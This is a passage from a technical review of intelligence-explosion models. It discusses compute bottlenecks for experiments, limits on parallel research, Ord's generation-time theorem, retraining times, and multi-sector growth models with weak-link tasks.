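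Historical data provide a rougher test of ρ. By one estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years to 2025, and research labour by three or four. So there was about 10,000 times less compute per researcher at the start of that period. If ρ is −0.4 and the two inputs matter equally today, compute would then have been such a tight bottleneck that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by less than 2%. That is hard to believe, and Davidson takes it as further evidence that ρ is above −0.2.

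The test is much weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, whose number hasn't grown in this way. Davidson thinks the number has fallen, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. Since algorithms kept improving at a steady pace, Davidson concludes that these experiments can't have been a tight bottleneck. But the number of researchers was growing throughout, and labour may have been the scarcer input until recently. If so, the steady progress doesn't show what happens when labour becomes 900 times more abundant.

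A company with OpenAI's chips would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI if its staff thought ten times more slowly and its best researcher were only as good as OpenAI's median one. This thought experiment supports Davidson, because it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of faster and better researchers ran out at exactly the human level. A sceptic can answer that the slow company would have more chips than it could use, whereas researchers at real companies keep asking for more, which suggests that compute already holds them back. Davidson still thinks the thought experiment is probably the strongest argument against the frontier-experiment version, because even slow researchers could use spare chips to search automatically through many designs.

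Davidson concludes that compute is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages but could well do so after a few orders of magnitude of progress. On this view, values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 make little difference until AI labour exceeds human labour by about five orders of magnitude. That seems too optimistic, because with 900 times the labour, the pace at −0.2 is already a third of the pace at 0, and r has fallen well below 1. Davidson very tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance of at least five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year on existing hardware.

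### Experiments that get cheaper

The best reply to the objection is that better software reduces the compute needed to run both AI researchers and experiments. If each needs half as much, the company has twice as much of both inputs, and in the CES formula this doubles the pace of research whatever σ is. Progress then accelerates if λ exceeds β, just as it would if labour and compute were easy substitutes.

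In practice, the costs of running researchers and running experiments might fall at different speeds. Whitfill analyzes this case and finds that substitutability matters only if the returns to research are high enough for an explosion in some areas but not in others. For example, if running researchers became rapidly cheaper while running experiments hardly did, experiments would again limit the whole loop.

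Chan and colleagues note, however, that this reply fails if experiments have to grow with frontier training runs. A company that doubles its efficiency can train, with the same chips, a model that used to need twice as many. If an informative experiment has to be 1% of the size of that training run, it still needs 1% as many chips as the run, so the company can't run any more experiments than before.

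The company could get around this limit by pausing work on more capable frontier models. It could use every efficiency gain to run existing AI and small experiments with less compute, then direct its enormous workforce at one large step forward. But this depends on getting the same capability from less and less compute, and improvements of that kind will probably reach their limit sooner than those that make frontier models more capable.

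### Estimates from 2026

Newer work hasn't produced a better estimate of σ. Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the pair's 2025 findings "inconclusive". Its own rough calibration of the feedback loop doesn't estimate σ either.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. In the CES formula with equal weights, 0.61 would cap the speed-up at about 3 times. Yet 49% of its simulations end in an explosion. Uncertainty about σ accounts for only about 2% of the uncertainty over whether one occurs, while the rate at which AI becomes more efficient accounts for 45%.

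We can learn little about experiments from these results, because the model leaves out the compute they need. Tadepalli's σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, and the model's compute only runs AI researchers. The bottleneck is the set of tasks that AI can't yet do, and it shrinks as AI improves. At σ = 0.61, halving that set raises the maximum pace of research about sixfold. A shortage of chips for experiments wouldn't shrink in this way, since automating more tasks doesn't create more chips. The baseline value of 0.61 comes from an economic model by Epoch AI. Such models rely on estimates for labour and capital in the wider economy, the kind of evidence that Davidson distrusts.

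Running AI researchers also takes chips away from experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They found no public data on how much AI companies spend on this, so outsiders can't tell how far AI labour has already displaced experiments.

To get a proper estimate, Cunningham and colleagues suggest a version of Ho and Whitfill's experiment in which teams get random amounts of labour as well as compute, perhaps using AI labour instead of people to save money. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

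The survey would be easy to run, but its answers would have to be implausibly precise to distinguish between values of ρ. With equal weights, twice the researchers would speed up research by 41% if ρ is 0, 40% if it is −0.2 and 38% if it is −0.4. With a hundred times the researchers, the speed-ups would be 10, 6 and 4 times. Those would be much easier to tell apart, but no manager has ever had a hundred times the researchers with the same number of chips.

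## Limits on parallel work and on the length of each cycle

Even a company with plenty of chips for experiments would run into limits on speed. Some research has to wait for the results of other research, and each improved AI takes time to build. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper about when a crash programme like the Manhattan Project could produce human-level AI, made both points informally. Extra money speeds up a project less if its researchers have to tackle the problems in sequence. And a single slow problem, perhaps one that needs lengthy training in the physical world, holds up the whole project. Two works from the summer of 2026 build these limits into growth models and conclude that the standard equations make a singularity look too easy.

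### A ceiling on how many researchers can work at once

The basic equation allows for duplicated work through λ, but each doubling of the workforce still speeds up research by the same percentage, however large the workforce already is. With λ = 0.6, a trillion times as many researchers would make progress about 16 million times as fast, so they would finish a decade of work in 20 seconds. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this kind of extrapolation is implausible.

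Suppose the managers of a robot factory want to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. Better tools could shorten the process. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once. But until such tools exist, only a limited number of engineers can usefully help.

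Trammell calls these tools parallelization technology. The term covers whatever helps researchers divide up work, coordinate it and put the results back together, such as the agent teams that Anthropic developed so that many AI agents could work on one project. Effective research input is whichever is scarcer, the raw input or the parallelization technology needed to use it. In the notation of the basic equation, one can express this by replacing L with the smaller of two numbers:

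growth rate of A = δ · min(L, P)^λ · A^(−β)

P is the largest number of researchers who can usefully work at the same time. It only matters when the workforce L exceeds it, because the extra researchers then add nothing. Scarce compute limits research in the same way in the CES formula when σ is zero. But researchers can raise P by inventing better ways to work together, whereas in a software-only loop they can't make more chips.

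Trammell distinguishes three cases by how quickly P rises once AI does the research. Suppose that each doubling of software, which also doubles the AI workforce, multiplies P by 2^φ. When P is the scarcer input, the growth rate is proportional to A^(φλ−β), so it rises only if φ is above β/λ, or 1/r. If r is above 1, the three cases are:

- φ is 1 or more. P keeps up with the workforce, and progress accelerates as in the basic equation.
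- φ is between 1/r and 1. P falls behind the workforce but still outpaces the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Progress accelerates, but more slowly.
- φ is exactly 1/r. P rises just fast enough to sustain exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating. (With a lower φ, it would slow down.)

With r = 1.2, the threshold for φ is 0.83, so every doubling of software has to raise the number of AI researchers who can work together by at least 78%. If φ is 0.9, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last instead of 7%, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 37 times as long as the first doubling instead of 15 times. A higher r lowers the required increase, to 41% per doubling when r = 2.

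In this model, an r above 1 is still necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient. Historical estimates of r provide little evidence about φ if, as Trammell thinks, a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to use them.

### How much parallel work AI research allows

However many chips researchers have, they cannot run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Trammell calculates that light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross a structure large enough to store them all. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they need earlier results to choose well.

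Many of the computations in an experiment also can't begin until others finish, a constraint Trammell calls serial depth. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each one takes technological advances such as faster chips. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work.

Coordination may be much easier for AI than for people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and context without years of education, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell thinks P could therefore make a large one-time jump when AI takes over the research. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff expected something similar in an afterthought to *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He argued that people communicate through very narrow channels, while the parts of a large machine would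 have rapid access to each other in every detail, so a machine with n times the processing capacity would do much more than n times as much science.

A company can also use better software to make each AI researcher think faster, instead of running more copies. Faster thinking needs no extra coordination, which is why, in Davidson and Houlden's example, 30 copies at 30 times human speed get more done than 900 copies at human speed. The researchers could also become more intelligent or more varied. At present, copies of one model share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Future training could make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

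These possibilities weaken the objection as it applies to thinking, but they do little to reduce the serial depth of experiments. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast still has to wait for a training run to finish. The limit on parallel work is therefore likely to matter most where the shortage of compute for experiments does too.

Nobody has measured how quickly P rises. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large populations of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT. There is already a public contest on this problem, which METR (2026) describes as a small-scale version of pretraining. Contestants try to train a language model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. As of April 2026, four recent contributions had come from AI agents. Trammell's experiment would show at what point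 additional agents mostly duplicate work, and how much that point shifts with better coordination tools.

The period has to be fixed because progress also slows as the easy improvements run out, which is a separate effect. Existing results don't distinguish the two effects. METR (2026) compares people and agents on NanoGPT by what they achieve on a given budget, which could pay for many agents at once or for one agent that works longer.

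The research paper behind Trammell's article also suggests examining past improvements to NanoGPT. If the improvements work independently of each other, researchers could have discovered them all at once, but if each depends heavily on the others, researchers probably had to discover them in sequence.

### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Ord looks at how long each improvement takes. In the basic equation with compute held constant, growth that keeps outpacing every exponential always reaches infinity on some date. Other equations behave differently, such as this one:

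dA/dt = A · log A

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is log A. An exponential has a constant growth rate, and log A eventually exceeds any constant, so A overtakes every exponential. The growth rate of A is also the speed at which log A rises. The equation therefore makes log A rise at a speed equal to itself, which means that log A grows exponentially:

log A(t) = log A₀ · e^t, or A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

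Since e^t is finite at every time t, A is finite too. A's order of magnitude doubles at regular intervals. If A starts at 10, it grows to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, then 10¹⁶, and each step takes the same amount of time.

For any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), one can find the date of the singularity by adding up the time that each small gain takes:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

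If the integral is finite and f(A) stays positive, there is a singularity at t*. When f(A) = A · log A, the integral is infinite, but raising the logarithm to the power 1.01 would make it finite.

Ord suggests that growth of this kind could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each contributed in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because researchers benefit weakly from each other's work. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist often associated with the technological singularity, preferred this form because it does not reach infinity in finite time. Ord accepts that it occupies a narrow zone between exponential and singular growth, and that duplicated work or harder-to-find ideas could easily move progress outside it. The zone becomes much wider once a model accounts for AI improving in steps.

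### The generation-time theorem

Feedback in AI research grows in steps that can each take months or years, because somebody has to find an improvement and build it into a new system before that system can help with the next one. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also grows in steps, but they are so short that a continuous curve describes the growth well enough. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, and the volume jumps each time it arrives.

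Ord calls the time for one pass around the loop the generation time. He proves that a quantity A that improves in such steps has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many cycles. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, since it means that infinitely many steps fit into a finite time.
- A eventually passes every finite level if the cycles continue forever. Ord calls this boundlessness.

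Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If A stays below some limit, it can't go to infinity no matter how many cycles take place. The conditions are also sufficient. If both hold, infinitely many cycles finish within some finite time, and A needs only finitely many of them to pass any given level. It therefore passes every level before that time is up, which is what a singularity means.

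A fixed generation time therefore rules out a singularity, and so does any minimum generation time, even one second, however large the improvements are. Suppose the cycles take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on units of time. These times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity even if each cycle multiplies A by 2^A. If the cycles instead take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, adding only 1 to A in each cycle produces a singularity after two units of time.

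Doubling times can't be substituted for generation times in this theorem. Suppose every cycle takes three months, and successive cycles multiply software by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from three months to 11 days within a year, and if the pattern continues it approaches zero. But each year has only four cycles, so software never becomes infinite.

### Solomonoff's series with a three-month minimum

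Ord illustrates the role of generation time with a simplified version of Solomonoff's 1985 model. Computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Then AI researchers take over, and each time computers become twice as fast, so do the researchers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

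After four years, computing speed is infinite. This requires researchers to finish the fortieth doubling in about a tenth of a millisecond, including any manufacturing and testing.

Now suppose that no cycle can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/4 years, or 3.75 years in total, but each later doubling takes three months. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, whereas without the limit they would be infinitely fast. After ten years they have doubled 29 times and are about 500 million times as fast. Growth has become exponential again, at 16-fold a year, compared with about 1.4-fold before AI took over.

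The original essay is more cautious than the simplified series. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that this would speed up to every two years once the artificial research community was as large as the human one. His equations also included society's spending on AI computers. They reach infinity after roughly 5, 11 or 22 years, sooner if spending is faster. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, and predicted only that the scientific community would become at least 100 times larger during the 11 years of his central case.

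### Six ceilings and four phases

A minimum generation time limits how fast AI can improve, but it sets no limit on how good AI can become. Ord lists six places where that second kind of limit could lie:

- Intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, could lose an unbalanced game, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems.
- Resources. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
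- The type of hardware. The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows.
- The type of algorithm. The best possible neural network may make much worse use of its computing power than some other design.
- Training data. An AI could be very intelligent but have no way to learn certain skills, especially ones that are hard to put into words.
- The AI that starts the process. Its own limitations might stall the climb before any of the other ceilings.

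Any of the other ceilings could stop an intelligence explosion long before it reaches the limit of intelligence itself, and different explosions could stop at different levels. People sometimes assume that an explosion would continue to that limit, and describe the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. The software ceiling in Davidson and Houlden's simulation mainly concerns algorithms and data on existing chips.

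In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, Forethought expects data limits to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. Developers currently draw on human experts to improve their training data. Progress would slow once AI surpasses those experts, because AI would then have to produce data better than any that exists. Forethought doesn't expect this to stop progress, since reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality.

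Ord thinks a minimum generation time is a particularly likely limit, and it explains the four phases he expects. Progress is exponential while people do the research, accelerates while automation shortens generation times, becomes exponential again once those times reach their minimum, and flattens near a ceiling. The third phase is exponential only if each cycle improves AI by a constant percentage. If each cycle instead added a constant amount, growth in that phase would approach a straight line.

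How long each phase lasts depends heavily on the minimum cycle length. Suppose each cycle doubles software, the first takes three months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before until it reaches the minimum. The table shows how long software would take to improve by 11 OOMs (about 37 doublings), the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range for the ceiling.

| Shortest possible cycle | Time to improve by 11 OOMs |
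|---|---|
| 3 months | 111 months |
| 1 month | 47 months |
| 1 week | 31 months |
| No minimum | 29 months |

With a minimum cycle length of one month, the acceleration lasts about 21 months and the machine-speed exponential lasts 26. With a minimum of one week, the machine-speed exponential lasts less than three of the 31 months, and AI reaches the ceiling almost as soon as it would with no minimum. So although any minimum rules out a singularity, only a fairly long one would noticeably delay progress.

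### Whether retraining sets the minimum

Training a frontier model takes about three months, so training time is the most obvious candidate for a minimum cycle length. Training runs have recently been getting longer, but Emberson and Edelman predicted in a 2025 analysis, cited by Chan and colleagues, that this growth would probably stop by around 2027.

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that companies could shorten training as software improves. When a new algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a model, a company can finish training in half the time instead of making the model more capable. Davidson's median estimate is that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For training to keep up with that pace, the company uses one more doubling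 to halve the length of its training runs. The pace then doubles after every six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining has a much larger effect on the most extreme scenarios. If the pace would otherwise have doubled with every software doubling, it now doubles with every two.

Davidson and Houlden add this rule to their simulation and find almost no effect:

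| Outcome | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more years of progress within 1 year | 56% | 57% |
| 3 or more years within 4 months | 41% | 41% |
| 10 or more years within 1 year | 17% | 19% |
| 10 or more years within 4 months | 12% | 14% |

The differences are small enough to be mostly random variation. The main simulation, which also leaves out retraining, gave 57% and 18% for progress within a year. Surprisingly, the obstacle doesn't lower any of the figures. One reason is that the rule also works in reverse. When progress slows, the company can let its training runs get longer again, so the slowdown is gentler too.

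In the median case, the rule makes the first eight doublings take very slightly longer, but the slowdown afterwards is milder, so software completes 26 doublings in 11.5 months instead of 12. Davidson and Houlden already allow for training time in their estimate of the initial speed-up, so the variant tests only how retraining affects later changes in pace.

The rule also assumes that companies can keep shortening their training runs as long as progress accelerates. A run consists of many updates to the model, each starting from the result of the last. If a company can't divide the work of each update among enough chips, a more efficient algorithm may not make the run much shorter. Davidson acknowledges that retraining could then slow an explosion much more. The simulation therefore provides no evidence about the minimum Ord has in mind.

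Retraining has a much larger effect in Davidson's simple spreadsheet models, which start suddenly with a long training run and software progress about ten times as fast as in 2025. They have no software ceiling, so he compares how long software takes to reach infinity:

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
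| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. Part of this delay arises because the models with retraining use half the chips for training, which leaves only half for research. Davidson concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs have become shorter by the time it starts or AI can improve a lot without retraining. The models with retraining still allow a singularity because they treat retraining as a continuous process that can become arbitrarily fast.

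### Improvements that need no new model

Some improvements to finished models, such as better tools, take effect almost immediately. In their earlier paper for Forethought, Eth and Davidson also concluded that there are possible ways around months-long training times.

Ord accepts that some feedback loops are very short. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines may take decades and better pretraining may take months, but an AI agent can redesign its own scaffold (the software that lets it use tools and plan its work) in seconds. He doubts the shortest loops can continue for long on their own. An agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold while the underlying model stays the same will probably find some improvements and then run out of them.

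Both claims can be true. A company would then make quick improvements to each model, see them tail off, and start again with the next one. The feedback loop would run faster than once every three months, but its average speed over a year would still depend on how often new models arrived. This matters most for the fastest explosions. Davidson and Houlden count three years of progress as 24 software doublings and ten years as 80. Fitting this progress into four months would require a doubling every five days in the first case and every day and a half in the second. With three-month training runs, at most one entirely new model could arrive in that time. The 41% and 12% probabilities that the simulation gives these outcomes therefore depend on much shorter training runs or on enormous gains without retraining.

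Doubling times also become short in slower forecasts. In the calculation based on Chan and colleagues, where progress becomes ten times faster within 17 months, the third doubling takes less than three months and the ninth takes about two weeks. In the equation, every improvement takes effect in the AI workforce immediately, although some would have to wait for the next model.

Suppose that in the worked case from the beginning, where r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a month, research continues all the time but the AI workforce improves only every three months, when a new model is ready. A thousandfold improvement then takes 15 months, instead of 7.5 with continuous improvement of the workforce. A millionfold improvement takes 21 months instead of 11, and 12 OOMs take 33 instead of 14. Progress still accelerates, with software improving fourfold in the first cycle and almost 200-fold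 in the eleventh. The delay is greatest towards the end, where the continuous equation gives many orders of magnitude of improvement in the last few weeks.

### How much the missing singularity matters

Even if a singularity is ruled out, progress in a year could still be arbitrarily large. Suppose that ideas never get harder to find and researchers never duplicate each other's work, so the improvement in each cycle is proportional to A², where A is the level of software. If a cycle always takes three months and the first one doubles A, then A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3 million and 10 trillion. That is 13 OOMs in 18 months, which would exceed most estimates of the ceiling. These assumptions are extremely optimistic, but the example shows that an explosion is possible even if cycles never get shorter.

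A · log A growth can also be hard to distinguish from singular growth. An A · log A curve that starts with the same speed and acceleration as the singular r = 1.2 curve takes 7.9 times the length of the first doubling to improve software by three OOMs, while the singular curve takes 7.5 times. The figures are 13 and 11 for six OOMs, and 20 and 14 for 12 OOMs. With realistic measurement errors, nobody could tell the curves apart during the first few OOMs, when the difference would be most useful to know.

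Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can't show whether a process has a singularity without strong assumptions about the equation, because the answer depends on the process's behaviour all the way to infinity. Finding that r is above 1 over some range is still evidence for an explosion, but forecasters should also look at whether r is changing and how far generation times could fall.

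An infinite value in a model may also have a harmless meaning. If an AI becomes perfectly reliable at a certain kind of task, the average time between its mistakes goes to infinity, while its share of correct answers only rises to 100%. Ord sees a similar problem in METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI can complete. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, but it could still be worse than people at learning from experience or at creative work.

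Ord's theorem is useful in practice because it identifies a quantity companies can measure, the generation time. He suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it. If those times stay at several months, the fastest explosions in the simulations become much less likely. If they fall to a week or two, the limit still holds mathematically but will do little to slow growth.

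## Models that add chips, investment and the wider economy

The software loop may run short of computing power, but over several years AI can add to the supply by helping to design better chips and by earning money to buy more of them. These loops are slow. A new chip factory often takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, according to a figure used in Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025).

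In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) put all of these loops into one model. They extend Jones's law for the growth of ideas to several sectors at once and ask when growth becomes "explosive", meaning faster than exponential.

### How the sectors feed each other

The model has research sectors for software, hardware and general productivity, which is the technology the rest of the economy uses to make goods and services. In each sector, AI does some tasks and people do the rest.

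The sectors reinforce each other through two loops. In the technological loop, better software and better chips each provide more AI labour, which speeds up research in every sector, including software and chips themselves. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

Whether these loops cause an explosion depends on three things: labour's share of income, how steeply the returns to research diminish in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. A stripped-down version of the model shows why. The amount of AI labour, M, is:

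M = S · H · I

S is the level of software, H is the computing power a dollar buys, and I is spending on chips, which rises in proportion to output. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks in a research sector, the research input is M^f · L^(1−f), where M is AI labour and L is human labour. Doubling AI labour then multiplies the research input by 2^f, and the sector's technology eventually doubles f · r times. For example, if AI does a tenth of hardware research and r is 5, each doubling of AI labour eventually leads to half a doubling of H.

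Adding up the effects of one doubling of AI labour gives the strength of the whole system:

R = f_S · r_S + f_H · r_H + f_Y + f_A · r_A / w

The first two terms are for software and hardware. The other two are for output, which rises because AI does a share f_Y of the work of producing goods and services and a share f_A of the research on general productivity. Dividing by w, labour's share of income, accounts for the further rise in output when businesses reinvest part of their gains in machines and buildings.

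Growth is explosive if R is above 1, because every doubling of AI labour leads to more than one further doubling. If R is below 1, a doubling leads to R further doublings, then R², then R³, for a total of 1/(1−R) doublings including the first. In this case AI amplifies growth, but growth stays exponential.

### Two weak loops that explode together

Two feedback loops can produce explosive growth together even if neither could alone. In the earlier case, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.75, so r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 11% longer than the last. Suppose these values apply to both software and hardware research, AI does all the work in both, and spending on chips stays constant.

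If only software improves, AI labour is proportional to S, and progress slows down:

growth rate of S = constant · S^0.6 · S^(−0.75) = constant · S^(−0.15)

The same happens if only hardware improves. But if the two improve in step, AI labour is proportional to S · H, which equals S²:

growth rate of S = constant · (S²)^0.6 · S^(−0.75) = constant · S^0.45

Ideas are as hard to find as before, but each group of researchers now also benefits from the other group's discoveries, so the combined strength is 0.8 + 0.8, or 1.6. Each doubling now takes 73% as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into less than four times the length of the first. A thousandfold improvement in both technologies takes about 3.6 times as long as the first doubling, while the same improvement in just one of them would take 17 times as long.

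In their 2025 research note on whether each loop would accelerate, Davidson and colleagues used the same rule of adding the r values. For chip technology, they began with an r of about 5, reduced it to 3 because researchers' thinking is only part of what hardware research needs, doubled it to 6 because better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI, and lowered it to 4 because the easy improvements are running out. The reduction to 3 assumes a labour share of 60%, and the reduction to 4 is a judgement.

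They thought acceleration was about 50% likely from software alone, 65% from chip technology alone and 75% from the two together. Adding the chip production loop raised the total to 90%. If the software and chip technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate by itself would be 82%, before counting any help they gave each other. Their estimate of 75% is lower because the same problem could weaken both loops. For instance, if research depends mostly on things other than intelligence, more intelligent AI won't help much with either software or chips.

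### A 13% threshold and a six-year singularity

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calibrate their model to historical data. In their model, growth becomes explosive once AI automates 13% of tasks in every sector. Automating 8% is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate.

The simplified version gives a similar threshold. Suppose r is 1.25 for software and 5 for hardware, as in an earlier model of Davidson's, and 0.3 for general productivity, with a labour share of 60%. If f is the same everywhere, R is (1.25 + 5 + 1 + 0.5) · f, or 7.75f, which passes 1 when f is about 13%.

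Hardware supplies almost two thirds of that total. Davidson and colleagues find that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring an explosion closer as automating a task in goods production, though the ratio is only five in the simplified version. The low threshold therefore depends heavily on hardware research staying as productive as it has been. In the simplified version, the threshold would rise to 17% if the r for hardware research fell from 5 to 3, and to 27% if it fell to 1.

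In a simple simulation calibrated to recent AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that a singularity occurs within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors.

A small amount of automation outside software can matter a lot when software is close to the threshold. In the simplified version, the 5% adds about 0.33 to R, so software's own r needs to be only about 0.68 instead of 1. If r were 0.5, near the middle of Ho and Whitfill's corrected estimates, 5% would not be enough, and AI would have to do about 8% of the work outside software. However, their correction assumes a fixed supply of chips, so it should be smaller when chips are also improving and growing in number.

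Davidson and colleagues warn that if the loops are only just strong enough to cross the threshold, output could take many decades to diverge. In the basic equation with λ = 0.6, the time to a singularity is 7 times the length of the first doubling if r is 1.6, 15 times if it is 1.2, and more than 120 times if it is 1.02. If the first doubling took a year, a small error in r could change the forecast from a few decades to more than a century.

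Ord's objection about generation times also applies to the six-year date. If each improvement in chips required a new factory, only about three rounds could finish in six years. Many improvements can be made in existing factories, and software can advance in the meantime, but an infinite result after so few rounds of chip-making can't be taken literally.

### Why the slowest task can dominate

The model assumes that enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of human labour, which favours an explosion. This assumption is built into the formula M^f · L^(1−f), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. If AI does half the tasks, a hundred times as much AI labour produces ten times as much output, and a million times as much produces a thousand times as much, even if people never get faster at the other half.

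Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in a 2019 chapter on AI and growth that tasks which are essential but hard to improve can hold back the whole economy. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such tasks "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026).

Suppose that each unit of a product requires one unit of each of ten tasks, and that all ten tasks take the same amount of labor. If AI learns to do nine of them in unlimited quantities at no cost, all the workers move to the tenth, and output rises tenfold. Further improvements in AI at the other nine tasks can't raise output any more.

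Real production is usually more flexible. The firm might redesign its houses to use fewer bricks, for example. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, gives a formula for the most that automation could then achieve. If AI does a share x of the tasks, and has unlimited labour for them, output rises by a factor of:

1 / (1−x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Here ρ is the same substitution parameter as in the analysis of experiments. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. *GATE* defaults to −0.65, derived from estimates for the whole economy. The table compares these values with the case of fixed proportions.

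| Share of tasks AI does | Fixed proportions | ρ = −0.65 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 | 5.8 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 34 | 64 |
| 90% | 10 | 350 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 120,000 | 1 million |

Weak links therefore limit output severely when AI does a fifth of the work, but fairly loosely when it does almost everything. The 13% threshold is at the severe end. With ρ at −0.5, automating 13% of tasks could never raise output by more than about half, so that much automation couldn't sustain an explosion by itself.

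As with experiments, growth would weaken well before it reached the limit. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening". It affects the condition for an explosion in the same way as a fall in f. If ρ is −0.5, r for hardware research is 5 and half of its tasks are automated, hardware research would contribute 2.5 to R when AI supplied as much labour per task as people do, 0.45 when it supplied 100 times as much, and 0.05 when it supplied 10,000 times as much. An explosion could start and then stop when R fell below 1.

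### Whether automation can outrun the bottleneck

Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, but they reply that AI won't keep doing the same set of tasks. If it takes over new ones quickly enough, this can offset the dampening and growth can still explode.

Under the formula for the maximum gain, with ρ at −0.5, halving the share of tasks that people still do raises the limit eightfold. If the human share halved every year, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, the limit would rise from 8 to 64 to 512. That growth is very rapid but still exponential. For the limit to rise faster than exponentially, each halving would have to come sooner than the last, or AI would have to take over every task.

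The reply is mathematically sound, but it shifts the disagreement to how quickly AI will take over the last tasks, which the model doesn't determine. The speed probably differs between sectors. In the six-year scenario, AI already does all software research, so no human tasks remain there as weak links, though experiments could still be one. The wider economy includes nursing, construction and chip-factory maintenance, which also require capable robots, and some jobs that laws may reserve for people.

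For that reason, weak links are a much better argument against an explosion in economic output than against one in AI capability. In Davidson's 2023 model, every sector has some tasks that only machines and equipment can do. With unlimited AI for all cognitive work but no additional equipment, he guesses that world output would rise only about sixfold, while hardware research would become about 100 times faster. (The full *Takeoff speeds report* gives about fourfold for output.) AI could be far ahead of human researchers while a lack of equipment still limited economic output.

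### An earlier forecast with rising investment

Davidson had already combined software, chips and spending in that 2023 model, to estimate how quickly AI would go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. He measures progress by the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software · computing power per dollar · dollars spent

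Davidson's best guess is that full automation takes four orders of magnitude more effective compute than 20% automation, but he finds anything from one to eight plausible. In a toy calculation, rising human investment alone would cover four orders of magnitude in eight years. A more careful simulation gives twelve years without AI's own contribution and five with it. Across 10,000 runs that varied all the inputs, the median time from 20% to full automation was about three years, with one run in ten taking less than ten months and one in ten more than twelve years.

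Investment has grown faster than the model assumed. Davidson expected that once companies recognised AI's economic potential, world spending on computing power would double about every three years. Computing power per dollar would at first double about as often, so the supply would double every year and a half. Epoch AI estimates, in a figure cited by Davidson and colleagues, that the world's stock of computing power for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022. Part of that growth presumably came from factories switching from other products to AI chips, which can't continue for ever.

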